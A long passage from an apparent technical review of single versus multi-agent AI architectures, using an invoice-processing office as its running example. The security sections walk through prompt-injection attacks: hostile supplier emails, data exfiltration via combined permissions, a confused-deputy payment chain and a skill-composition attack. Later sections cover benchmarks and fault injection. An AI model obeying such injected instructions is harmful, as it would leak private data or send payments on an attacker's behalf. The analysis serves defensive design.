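Suppose the company keeps the four copies of Design A but lets only one of them read the mail. Only one agent is then exposed instead of four, but it still holds all four permissions, so an attacker needs to capture only that agent. Now suppose the company uses Design B, but the orchestrator forwards each complete email to every specialist. Each specialist holds only one permission, but a malicious email may directly capture all of them, including the payments agent.

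| Arrangement | Agents that read suppliers' emails | Most permissions that one of them holds | Permissions that hostile text can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Copies, only one of which reads mail | 1 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Design B, full emails go to every agent | 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Design B, orchestrator passes on any request | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Design B, specialists return only checked values | 1 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

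Only the last arrangement keeps both gains, but it is the least flexible. A supplier's explanation of an unusual invoice does not fit into a supplier number and a sum. If the company lets the inbox agent pass on such explanations as free text, hostile instructions can get through again.

### Dangerous combinations of permissions

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart, which a count of reachable permissions does not reflect. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting private data and sending it out. A single tool can supply all three properties. Willison's example is a connector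 for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes where others could see them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this into a design rule. It labels three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

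"Change state" covers actions with lasting effects, such as a payment. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. A session is a run with its own context window, the text that the model works from. A task that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person approving each action. An email assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or wait for approval before it writes to anyone new.

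Willison explains in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also covers other kinds of harm. He later objected to Meta's rule because an agent with [A] and [C] can still do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' mail and can send mail might send fraudulent messages in the company's name. Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

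Every copy in Design A has all three properties. In Design B, the inbox agent has [A], and it has [B] because an inbox contains private messages. The records agent has [B], the payments agent has [B] and [C], and the mail agent has [C]. Judged by its own permissions, no specialist breaks the rule. Each also runs in its own session if the orchestrator starts it with a fresh context.

An attacker can still recombine the divided privileges through messages between agents. For example, an attacker could send an email instructing the inbox agent to report an urgent request for the company's list of bank accounts. The orchestrator would then have the records agent read the list and the mail agent send it. This theft requires an instruction to pass from the inbox agent towards the records agent, and private data to pass from the records agent towards the mail agent. The company can prevent it by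 blocking either flow, for instance by restricting the inbox agent's reports to checked values or the mail agent to fixed letters with no free text.

Checking each part separately can miss such a path. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a single agent with several "skills", or add-on packages for particular tasks. An attacker posing as a business partner emailed a request for audit-related messages and named an installed skill for sending mail. The user asked the agent only to check the inbox and handle what was needed, and the agent sent the messages to the attacker, although neither skill it used was malicious. Inspecting each specialist's tool list in Design B would have the same limitation.

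A shared file can also recombine privileges that were split between agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) considers an agent that reads sensitive data and writes a file, and a second agent that reads the file and then tries to send data out. It proposes a "sensitive" label that passes from the first agent to the file, and from the file to the second agent. The enforcing software then blocks the second agent from sending anything until an authorised step has removed the sensitive content. This protection applies only to files and tools that the software controls, because the label does not follow data that the agents exchange in other ways.

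Where agents have to exchange free text, limiting its length can limit how much private information leaks. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents that extend themselves, gives an example with two agents. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while the researcher agent can search indexes of published papers but cannot see the project. They communicate only by mail, which the private agent uses to request searches. If the private agent's messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, everything the researcher sends out can reveal at most k bytes of information about the project, however many searches it runs. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

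The bound assumes that the researcher has no other source of information about the project, and *L3M* does not yet enforce a length limit. A small message can also do damage. A limit of 200 bytes would protect most of a long supplier list, but it would still let through six 32-character passwords.

### How a delegated request loses its limits

Surapani and colleagues trace a confused-deputy attack through an office much like this one. Its orchestrator reads the inbox itself. The path has six steps:

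1. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text includes a request for some further action, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without the read-only limit.
5. The tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
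6. The service that receives the call verifies the caller's identity, but has no means of knowing that text in an email led the orchestrator to exceed the user's authority.

Step 4 removes the limit on authority. By step 3, the attacker's request has reached the orchestrator, but no agent has yet acted outside the user's read-only instruction. After step 4, the finance subagent has a request that looks ordinary and the right credential for it, so stronger passwords or better identity checks at the end would make no difference. The path is hypothetical, but security researchers have demonstrated a similar one between agents in ServiceNow's business software.

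*Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the rule that step 4 breaks. If a request passes through k handovers, and Cⱼ is the set of operations that handover j allows, then the authority D at the end of the chain must satisfy

D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

The sign ∩ means what the sets have in common, and ⊆ means that D contains nothing beyond that. In this example, the user allowed the orchestrator to read invoices, and the orchestrator asked the finance subagent to pay one. The two sets have nothing in common, so the subagent has no authority to pay. The software can apply this rule only if the request includes the user's limit, and mechanisms that narrow authority on delegation are meant to ensure that it does.

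*CAPMAS* (2026) gives a stricter rule, under which an agent may use only the privileges that every participant in the chain has. Applied literally, this rule would stop Design B from working, because its orchestrator has none of the four permissions. The company would have to give the orchestrator all four to let the specialists work, which would make the orchestrator more dangerous. Limits on each handover avoid this problem, because an agent can be allowed to request a payment without being able to make one.

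### The orchestrator as the point where privilege gathers

The orchestrator in Design B reaches all four permissions and also gathers information. The inbox agent can see who has written to the company, the records agent can see what the company owes, and the orchestrator receives reports from both. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine results from several permitted sources to infer something that no single source discloses. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts might work out a relationship that appears in none of them.

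The orchestrator's authority depends on how the company links the orchestrator to the person who starts the work. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes two simple options, both unsatisfactory. If every agent inherits that person's full authority, the system breaks the rule of least privilege. For example, an accountant who can also run the payroll would pass that power to agents that only need to process invoices. If each agent acts only under its own identity, it may lack the authority to finish the task.

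Whether the concentration is worse than in Design A depends on what the orchestrator reads. Design A has four agents that can reach everything and read mail from strangers, while in Design B with checked values only the orchestrator can reach everything, and it reads only those values. By this measure Design B is safer, and the company can focus its monitoring on one agent. But if the orchestrator goes wrong, through a bad instruction or a flaw in its model, the separation between the specialists gives no protection.

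For routine invoices, the company could replace the orchestrator with an ordinary program that puts each invoice through the same steps. The program would have the same access as the orchestrator, but an instruction hidden in an invoice could not change the program's steps. Unusual invoices would go to a person.

Requiring a second approval for payments would reduce the orchestrator's reach without removing its flexibility. If the bank accepts a payment only with a separate approval, and the orchestrator cannot direct the approver, it can use three permissions alone but needs help to use the fourth. An approving agent that takes instructions from the orchestrator would add nothing, because both the payment and its approval would be within the orchestrator's reach. A human approver doesn't take instructions from the orchestrator but may still depend on it for information. Surapani and colleagues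 recommend showing the approver the details of the action and the sources that influenced it. An approver who sees only the orchestrator's summary of an invoice can't tell whether the orchestrator was misled.

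## Experiments comparing the work of identical and specialised agents

Dividing the invoice office's work among specialists has drawbacks even if nobody attacks the system. Design B needs more messages and model calls than Design A, and its orchestrator needs monitoring. These drawbacks are easier to accept if specialists do better work than generalists, which researchers have tested on benchmarks (sets of tasks with known answers). The specialists differed in different ways from one experiment to another, which explains why the results seem to conflict.

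### Titles, procedures and tools

Orogat and colleagues tested specialisation as part of MAFBench, their benchmark suite for multi-agent frameworks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, five datasets. For each one it had to write a machine-learning program that predicts a value, such as the number of stars in a Yelp review. They then ran the programs and scored the predictions. The model, data and task stayed the same, while the help that the agent received varied:

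- a role label alone (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer);
- a role label and a plan that the model wrote for itself;
- an expert procedure, meaning instructions on method that follow the way data scientists work;
- a tool that profiles the dataset, listing each column's type, its number of distinct values and its gaps, without recommending any method.

In each condition they also ran the agent with no label. Four of the datasets involve sorting items into classes, and for these they reported the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of items put in a class that belong there) with recall R (the share of a class's items that the program finds):

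F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores were as follows. The ranges cover the runs with and without labels.

| Dataset | Label or no label | With the model's own plan | With expert procedure | With data-profile tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.0 | 64.3–67.0 | 62.0–78.6 |
| EU-IT | 34.8–35.0 | 35.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 18.7–32.7 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 42.0 | 96.0–100 | 38.9–41.0 |
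| Volkert | 65.0–65.8 | 65.0–66.0 | 94.5–95.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

A label alone changed the score by half a point at most. The model probably wrote much the same program whatever its label, and its own plan did not help either. The expert procedure made a large difference on three datasets. The tool helped on WiFi, where the agent lacked information about the data, but not on Yelp or Volkert, where it lacked a method. The tool made the results worse on EU-IT, which Orogat and colleagues attribute to the profile steering the model towards columns it could not use well. On the fifth dataset, Utility, where the program predicts a number, the average error was about 0.067 without the tool and ranged from 0.049 to 0.070 with it.

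Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once. With the tool, the WiFi score was 62.0 without a label and 78.6 with the label "researcher", but we cannot tell from one run whether the label or chance made the difference. The perfect scores on Yelp are also questionable, because a program that predicts star ratings without error may have had access to a column that reveals them.

An expert procedure is knowledge, so an operator can copy it to every agent. In Design A, the operator could add instructions for spotting a suspicious change of bank account to the prompts of all four copies without giving any of them a new permission. The largest gains in this test therefore don't justify dividing tools or data access.

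### Roles within a team

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGroupChat-V2*, found a much larger effect from roles. Their system solves problems through a group chat between agents. They tested it on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with every agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. They compared groups in which every agent had the role "math expert" with groups in which each agent had its own job: finding errors, logical reasoning, understanding the problem, calculating, or verifying the solution. The groups had two to five agents and talked for two to five rounds.

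Average accuracy rose from 32.5% with two agents to 53.5% with five when the agents had specialised roles, but fell from 34.5% to 31.5% when their roles were identical. A single score on 100 problems has a standard error of nearly five points, so the three-point fall may be due to chance, but the 22-point gap between the five-agent groups is hard to explain by chance.

Both studies defined the roles only in text. But an agent given a title such as "researcher" still has to do the whole task, whereas Gu and colleagues told each agent which part of the work to do and assigned two of the five to look for mistakes. Both results fit the idea that a role helps if it changes how the agents do the work.

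If that is right, role titles alone should make little difference, even in a team. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested groups in which every agent ran on the same model but had its own persona, such as "an expert mathematician" or "a careful logician". Adding personas raised the best accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0% when the agents voted and from 65.5% to 66.1% when they debated. The apparent conflict between MAFBench and *AgentGroupChat-V2* therefore comes mostly from the researchers using "role" to mean different things, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

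The gain that Gu and colleagues measured looks smaller when compared with a single agent's results. In their main experiment, one Qwen2.5-72B agent reasoning step by step solved 48.25% of a larger set of problems at the same level of difficulty. The groups of identical experts did much worse, so much of the specialised team's improvement only recovered what group discussion had lost. The two-agent specialised team also lacked three of the five jobs, so each extra agent added a missing one. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, the full specialised system scored 70.3%, while the same model answering directly scored 73.7%.

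### One agent in place of a team

If the members of a team share a model, one agent may be able to play all of their roles in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by keeping a single conversation and adding each role's instructions when its turn comes. It also proves that the single agent and the team produce the same distribution of conversations under three conditions:

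- a tool always returns the same result for the same input;
- the choice of the next role depends only on the visible conversation and the tool results;
- the model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both arrangements use the same random numbers.

The proof goes turn by turn. Both arrangements start with the same conversation. At each turn they send the same model the same instructions and history, so they get the same distribution of replies, and the conversations still match when the next turn begins.

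The experiments used GPT-4o-mini to run workflows from two automatic design methods, AFlow and OneFlow. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
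| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

A single agent equalled or slightly beat the OneFlow team on all six benchmarks. It scored lower than the AFlow team on four of them, trailing by 3.7 points on HotpotQA. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark that requires tools, a single agent matched the success rate of both teams.

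A single conversation is also cheaper, because the model can reuse stored calculations for text it has already processed, while separate agents often have to process the same text again. The estimated cost of running AFlow's workflow on HotpotQA fell from $1.44 to $0.53 in a single conversation, assuming ideal reuse of stored calculations. In a test with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, the time per HumanEval problem hardly changed (55.0 seconds for the team and 53.5 for one agent), while accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

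The way agents hand over work also affects how many model calls they make and how much text they take in. Orogat and colleagues had agents in four roles plan the same trip in two frameworks. When the developer fixed the order of work, the agents made four model calls and took in 138 tokens, the word fragments that models process. When the agents delegated to each other, they made seven calls and took in 2,677 tokens.

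Applied to the invoice office, the cheapest arrangement in these tests is a single agent with all four permissions. The scaffolding could switch on the payment tool only during the payment step, but a hostile email from the inbox step would still be in the conversation then. The proof assumes that every role sees the whole conversation, so it does not cover the version of Design B in which specialists return only checked values.

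Teams often use more computation than a single agent, which can make their design look better than it is. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five team designs under the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. The study used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and two sets of questions that require several linked facts, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

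Two of the designs correspond to specialised and identical agents. The role-divided team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic, and an aggregator combined their work. In the group of identical workers, each answered the whole question independently and a judge chose one answer. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Role-divided team | Identical workers |
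|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. Above 100 tokens, the single agent had the highest average at every limit. The role-divided team did about five points better than the identical workers at 500 and 1,000 tokens, probably because identical workers use up a small allowance by repeating each other's work. At 10,000 tokens, all three were within a point of each other.

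Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with the data-processing inequality, the same theorem that limits leaks through short messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C gives about Y, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages between agents can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A team can still outperform a single agent that uses its input poorly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. A team that worked through the question in steps did better than a single agent when they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.

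The inequality compares the team with an agent that is allowed to see everything. A company that divides data access for security deliberately withholds some of that information, so it may have to accept some loss of accuracy to limit what a captured agent can learn. The figures at high token limits suggest that the loss from dividing roles can be small, a point or less on average. They don't measure the loss from dividing access, because every agent in the role-divided team received the full question.

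### Whether identical agents make the same mistakes

Design A depends on one copy succeeding where another fails, and the common-cause calculation showed how much of this advantage is lost if the copies fail together. Yang and colleagues studied this indirectly, by measuring how much each kind of group gained from extra members. Groups of 2 to 16 agents worked on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, either voting once or debating for four rounds. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small and from 2023 or 2024.

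| Group | Voters needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Identical groups stopped improving at about four agents, as one would expect if the copies mostly repeat each other's mistakes. But the scores for single-model groups are averages over the three models, so a mixed group may do better partly because it includes the strongest of them. In a separate comparison, both groups used the same three models and differed only in their personas. Sixteen voters with different personas scored 81.1%, sixteen without them scored 73.6%, and two with different personas scored 72.5%. These results support the value of variety, but not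 the claim that two varied agents can replace sixteen. It is also unclear why personas add so little to single-model groups and so much to mixed ones.

Yang and colleagues explain the plateau with the idea of an effective channel, an independent source of evidence about the answer. Agents that reason in almost the same way count as one channel. Let H be the uncertainty about the answer before any agent has spoken, and α the chance that a new channel supplies a given piece of missing evidence. After K channels, the average remaining uncertainty is at most

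(1 − α)ᴷ × H

If α is 0.3, for example, two channels leave at most 49% of the uncertainty and four leave at most 24%. Extra copies help only if they raise K. The formula assumes that the channels find evidence independently, which real agents may not do.

Because nobody can observe K directly, Yang and colleagues estimate it from how similar the agents' written answers are. The estimate, K*, is 1 if all the answers mean the same thing and equals the number of agents if the answers have nothing in common. On ARC, a benchmark of science questions, giving different personas to voters running on the same model raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised K* less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents can therefore word their reasoning differently and still make the same errors, so K* is a poor substitute for counting shared failures.

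Tran and Kiela published counts that let us calculate how often a single agent and a step-by-step team fail on the same questions. Both systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions. The single agent failed on 786 and the team on 838. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 561 questions, but both failed on 714. The team was wrong on 91% of the questions the single agent got wrong, compared with 32% of those it got right. With Qwen3-30B, the figures were 93% and 31%. Dividing the reasoning into steps did not make the team's failures independent of the single agent's, partly because some questions are hard for any system.

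When both were wrong, they usually pursued different candidate answers, so a company that compared the two would often notice a problem even though neither had the right answer. It would be less likely to notice if the errors matched. In the study of different models that Gradient Institute cites, about 60% of errors matched, compared with the 33% expected if two models chose at random among three wrong options. An operator therefore has to measure how often their errors overlap on its own tasks before counting agents on different models as independent checks.

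### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Orogat and colleagues ran their planning test on models from 2026, but not their specialisation test. Asking for a free-form plan raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B on GSM8K from 13.0% to 28.7%, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.7% without a plan and 96.8% with one. Expert procedures may likewise help a model less if it already knows the method. Orogat and colleagues also warn that roles may have different effects in models that follow instructions better.

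Almost none of the experiments divided permissions among the agents. A bad choice lowered an agent's score but could not send money to the wrong account, so accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence of security. A clean test of Design B, in which only the agents' tools and data access vary, would have to count both the invoices completed and those that failed for lack of access.

The scoring also didn't account for private data. A team whose agents copy whole records into their messages may well score higher than one whose agents share only what each task needs, because less information is lost. On a benchmark, this would count as better teamwork, but in the invoice office, copying whole records would undo the division of data access.

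Finally, the tasks were short. Most ended with one answer or one program, whereas agents in an office might rely for months on stored facts that later change. Orogat and colleagues tested memory separately and found that none of the frameworks had a built-in way to correct or delete a stored fact. Scores stayed below 5 out of 100 on questions that required combining several updated facts. If a supplier changes its bank account, an agent that still has the old one stored could send a payment there.

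## Experiments that make one agent fail

Fault injection means deliberately breaking only one part of a system and measuring how much worse the whole system performs. In the invoice office, a tester could switch off the records agent for a day, or change a digit in every account number it reports, and count the invoices that go wrong. This shows how much harm a failure does once it has happened and whether the other agents notice it, but not how often agents fail.

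### One faulty agent in six systems

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent at a time faulty in six multi-agent systems, without telling the other agents. Each system worked on up to four tasks: 164 programming problems from HumanEval, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers compared structures and tasks on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but varied the error rate and error type only on GPT-3.5.

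Huang and colleagues introduced errors in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions so that the agent keeps doing its job but adds mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before other agents receive them. By default, it replaces 20% of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. AutoInject controls the error rate more precisely, because agents told to make errors don't follow the instruction exactly. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 agents to put errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents put errors in 1.6% on average.

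The six systems use three structures. In a linear system, messages travel one way down a chain. In a flat system, agents exchange messages in both directions as equals. A hierarchical system combines the two, with one agent above the rest. Averaged over both models and both kinds of error, scores (out of 100) fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. AutoTransform lowered scores in linear systems more with the stronger model, by 37.1 points on GPT-4o compared with 17.4 on GPT-3.5, apparently because GPT-4o is better at following an instruction to make subtle mistakes.

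Code generation suffered most, with an average loss of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Huang and colleagues also used AutoTransform to damage a single GPT-3.5 agent, with no other agent to correct it. Its programming score fell from 58.4 to 3.9, but its translation score stayed at 68.4. Either the agent failed to make translation errors or the score did not register them, so the small translation losses are weak evidence about teamwork. Invoices are more like code, since one wrong digit in an account number spoils the whole payment.

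Frequent small errors did more harm than rare large ones. With GPT-3.5, the six systems averaged 64.7 on code with no injected errors, 60.6 when AutoInject altered one message in five, and 39.2 when it altered every message. Putting more errors in each altered message, while still altering only one in five, lowered the score to about 53, but raising the share of bad lines from 40% to 60% did not lower it further. Other agents notice a message full of mistakes and ask for a new one. Such a request can even improve the work. In one case, an agent asked for a correction to an injected error, and the programmer also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned.

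### Spare answers behind the hierarchy

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchical systems to what the top agent can see. In MAD, a debate system, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. This redundancy is the same advantage that spare copies provide in the reliability formulas, and it doesn't require a hierarchy. An orchestrator that receives only one answer to each part of a task has no other answer to compare it with, even though it has authority over the specialists.

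The results for individual systems support this reading. The table gives all six systems' scores on the programming problems with GPT-3.5, both without interference and with AutoInject altering a fifth of the lines in every message from one agent.

| System | Structure | Damaged agent | Agent that gives the final output | Healthy | Damaged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
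| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| CAMEL | Flat | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchical system, lost as many points on code as MetaGPT, a chain, though AgentVerse lost a smaller share of its score without a faulty agent. MAD lost far less than either. So most of the advantage of hierarchical systems on code comes from MAD, the only one with two agents doing the same job.

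In the table, the damaged agent's role also changed with the system's structure. It was a coder in one system, a debater in another and a solver in a third. Damaging one of two debaters removes half of the answers, while damaging the only coder affects all of the code. The averages therefore don't show how much of the difference between 5.5 and 23.7 points comes from structure rather than from the importance of the agent that Huang and colleagues chose to damage.

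A smaller test in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of structure. Huang and colleagues compared two groups of four GPT-3.5 agents. One had a leader and three workers, and in the other every agent was connected to every other. On the arithmetic questions, the accuracy of the group with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with AutoTransform and to 28% with AutoInject. The fully connected group's accuracy fell from 28% to 20% and 16% respectively. The leader helped, but there were only 50 questions, so the losses were three or four correct answers in the group with a leader and four to six in the other.

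### Which role costs most

Separating the effect of an agent's role from that of the system's structure requires keeping the system fixed and damaging its agents one at a time. Huang and colleagues did this for two systems on the programming problems. In CAMEL, damaging the user agent, which gives the instructions, left a score of 25.3, while damaging the assistant that carries them out left 29.3. In MetaGPT, damaging the product manager left 22.0 and damaging the coder left 26.8. Both systems scored lower when the damaged agent was the one that hands out work, which Huang and colleagues attribute to that agent's control over all the later steps. CAMEL's assistant, for instance, has the role of following instructions and rarely recognises a bad one.

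Gaps of four or five points on 164 problems are weak evidence. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of AutoTransform, but the assistant and coder scores are the same as the AutoInject scores in the table above, so it may mix the two methods.

Damaging two agents of AgentVerse at once had a larger effect. With no faulty agents, the system answered 28% of the arithmetic questions correctly. With AutoTransform, a faulty solver lowered this to 16%, a faulty solver and critic to 14%, and a faulty solver and planner to 2% (one question out of 50). With AutoInject, the system scored 14% with a faulty solver and critic and 12% with a faulty solver and planner, so only AutoTransform clearly showed that the planner was especially important.

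Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, report a much bigger gap between roles. They used star-shaped systems, in which a central agent assigns work to the others. They planted one false statement with either the central agent or a worker, then measured how widely the agents came to rely on it. In LangGraph, the statement spread to 100% of the system from the central agent and 9.7% from a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Workers that talk only through a central agent can't pass an error to each other unless that agent repeats it.

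Zheng and colleagues, who used weaker models as the hostile agents, also compared the centre of a star network with its edge. Each group had one strong model and six weaker ones. With the strong model at the centre, the group settled on the right answer to nine of ten mathematics questions and nine of ten safety questions. With the strong model at an edge and a weaker one at the centre, it got eight mathematics questions and one safety question right. The strong model's position therefore mattered much more for the safety questions than for mathematics, although ten hand-picked questions per task cannot show how general the effect is.

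The location of the fault explains how these results fit together. A central agent contains a worker's error if it can recognise the error or doesn't pass it on, but its own errors reach all the workers. Design B therefore has some protection if the inbox agent misreads an invoice, and very little if the orchestrator misunderstands the company's payment rules.

### How one error reaches the other agents

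Xie and colleagues tracked how an error spread from message to message in six frameworks. In each, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work. They counted an agent as infected if it repeated the notice or relied on it, and as healthy if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks every agent ended up infected, and some of those five had a reviewer or quality-assurance role. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached all the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it. In groups where every agent talks to every other, the spread took no more than three steps.

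They describe this with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error at step t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − (1 − βs₁(t))(1 − βs₂(t)) …]

β is the chance that one infected message persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the error. The first term covers infected agents that stay infected. The second covers healthy agents that become infected. The product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads and gives the chance that none of those messages persuades it, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

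In groups where every agent talks to every other, the best-fitting β was 0.37, meaning that one infected colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time and three together do so 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). In chains, β was 0.92. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 in every structure, so agents almost never gave up the error once they had accepted it.

When few agents are infected, the model predicts that an error will grow if

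βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agents read each other's messages, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly those connections amplify whatever enters them. For a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is 2. For five agents that all read each other's messages, it is 4. For a one-way chain it is 0, so the condition gives no warning, even though an error can travel down the whole chain. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

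The almost total infection also depends on where the error started. The notice was part of the agents' instructions, which agents are built to rely on. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final output in close to 0% of runs in most settings, with one exception, 46.7% in MetaGPT. Agents therefore do reject some errors from other agents. In the invoice office, a wrong payment rule in the orchestrator's instructions would be more dangerous than a stray false remark from the mail agent.

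Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. The amount of work someone would have to check naturally grows with time, so these figures aren't evidence that the agents resisted correction.

### Random failures among interchangeable agents

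Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied a milder kind of failure in groups whose agents have no separate tools or data. Ten to twenty agents, all running on Qwen2.5-32B, answered the same question, read some of their colleagues' answers, revised their own over three rounds and then voted. In each round, every agent had a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience R is

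R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

Resilience is the average accuracy over all error rates from 0 to 1, divided by F(0), the accuracy without errors. A lone agent whose random answers were always wrong would score 0.5, because its accuracy would fall in a straight line to zero as the error rate rises to 1. Because the score is relative to F(0), a group can have high resilience and low accuracy. One example in the study has a resilience of 0.812 and an accuracy of 40.6%.

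*ResMAS* is a method for designing such groups. It trains a model to choose the links between agents, then rewrites each agent's instructions using cases in which other agents corrected or misled it. Zhou and colleagues compared it with four existing methods, and the table shows results for the smallest and largest groups on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

| Method | What it optimises | 10 agents, 10 links | 20 agents, 60 links |
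|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | Links | 0.490 | 0.558 |
| OPRO | Instructions | 0.785 | 0.845 |
| TextGrad | Instructions | 0.756 | 0.820 |
| GPTSwarm | Links and instructions | 0.752 | 0.846 |
| *ResMAS* | Links and instructions | 0.813 | 0.853 |

OPRO and TextGrad had only random links and still did far better than G-Designer, so the wording of the instructions seems to matter more here than the pattern of links. One set of instructions that *ResMAS* produced tells the agent to look for valid insights in other agents' answers and to be wary of misleading ones. The advantage of *ResMAS* over the next best method shrank from 0.028 to 0.007 as the group grew, so careful design adds little when there are enough copies of the agent.

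Training the model that designs the links took 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Rewriting the instructions then cost at most about $0.90 for each task and group size. More agents also require more model calls on every question, whatever the design.

Zhou and colleagues found that resilience generally rises with the number of links between agents, whereas in Xie and colleagues' model more links help an error to spread. The results differ because the studies use different kinds of error. In the first, the errors are random answers that disagree with each other, so an agent that reads several others can usually find the sensible answer among them. In the second, agents pass on the same false notice, which looks better supported to an agent that reads more of the others.

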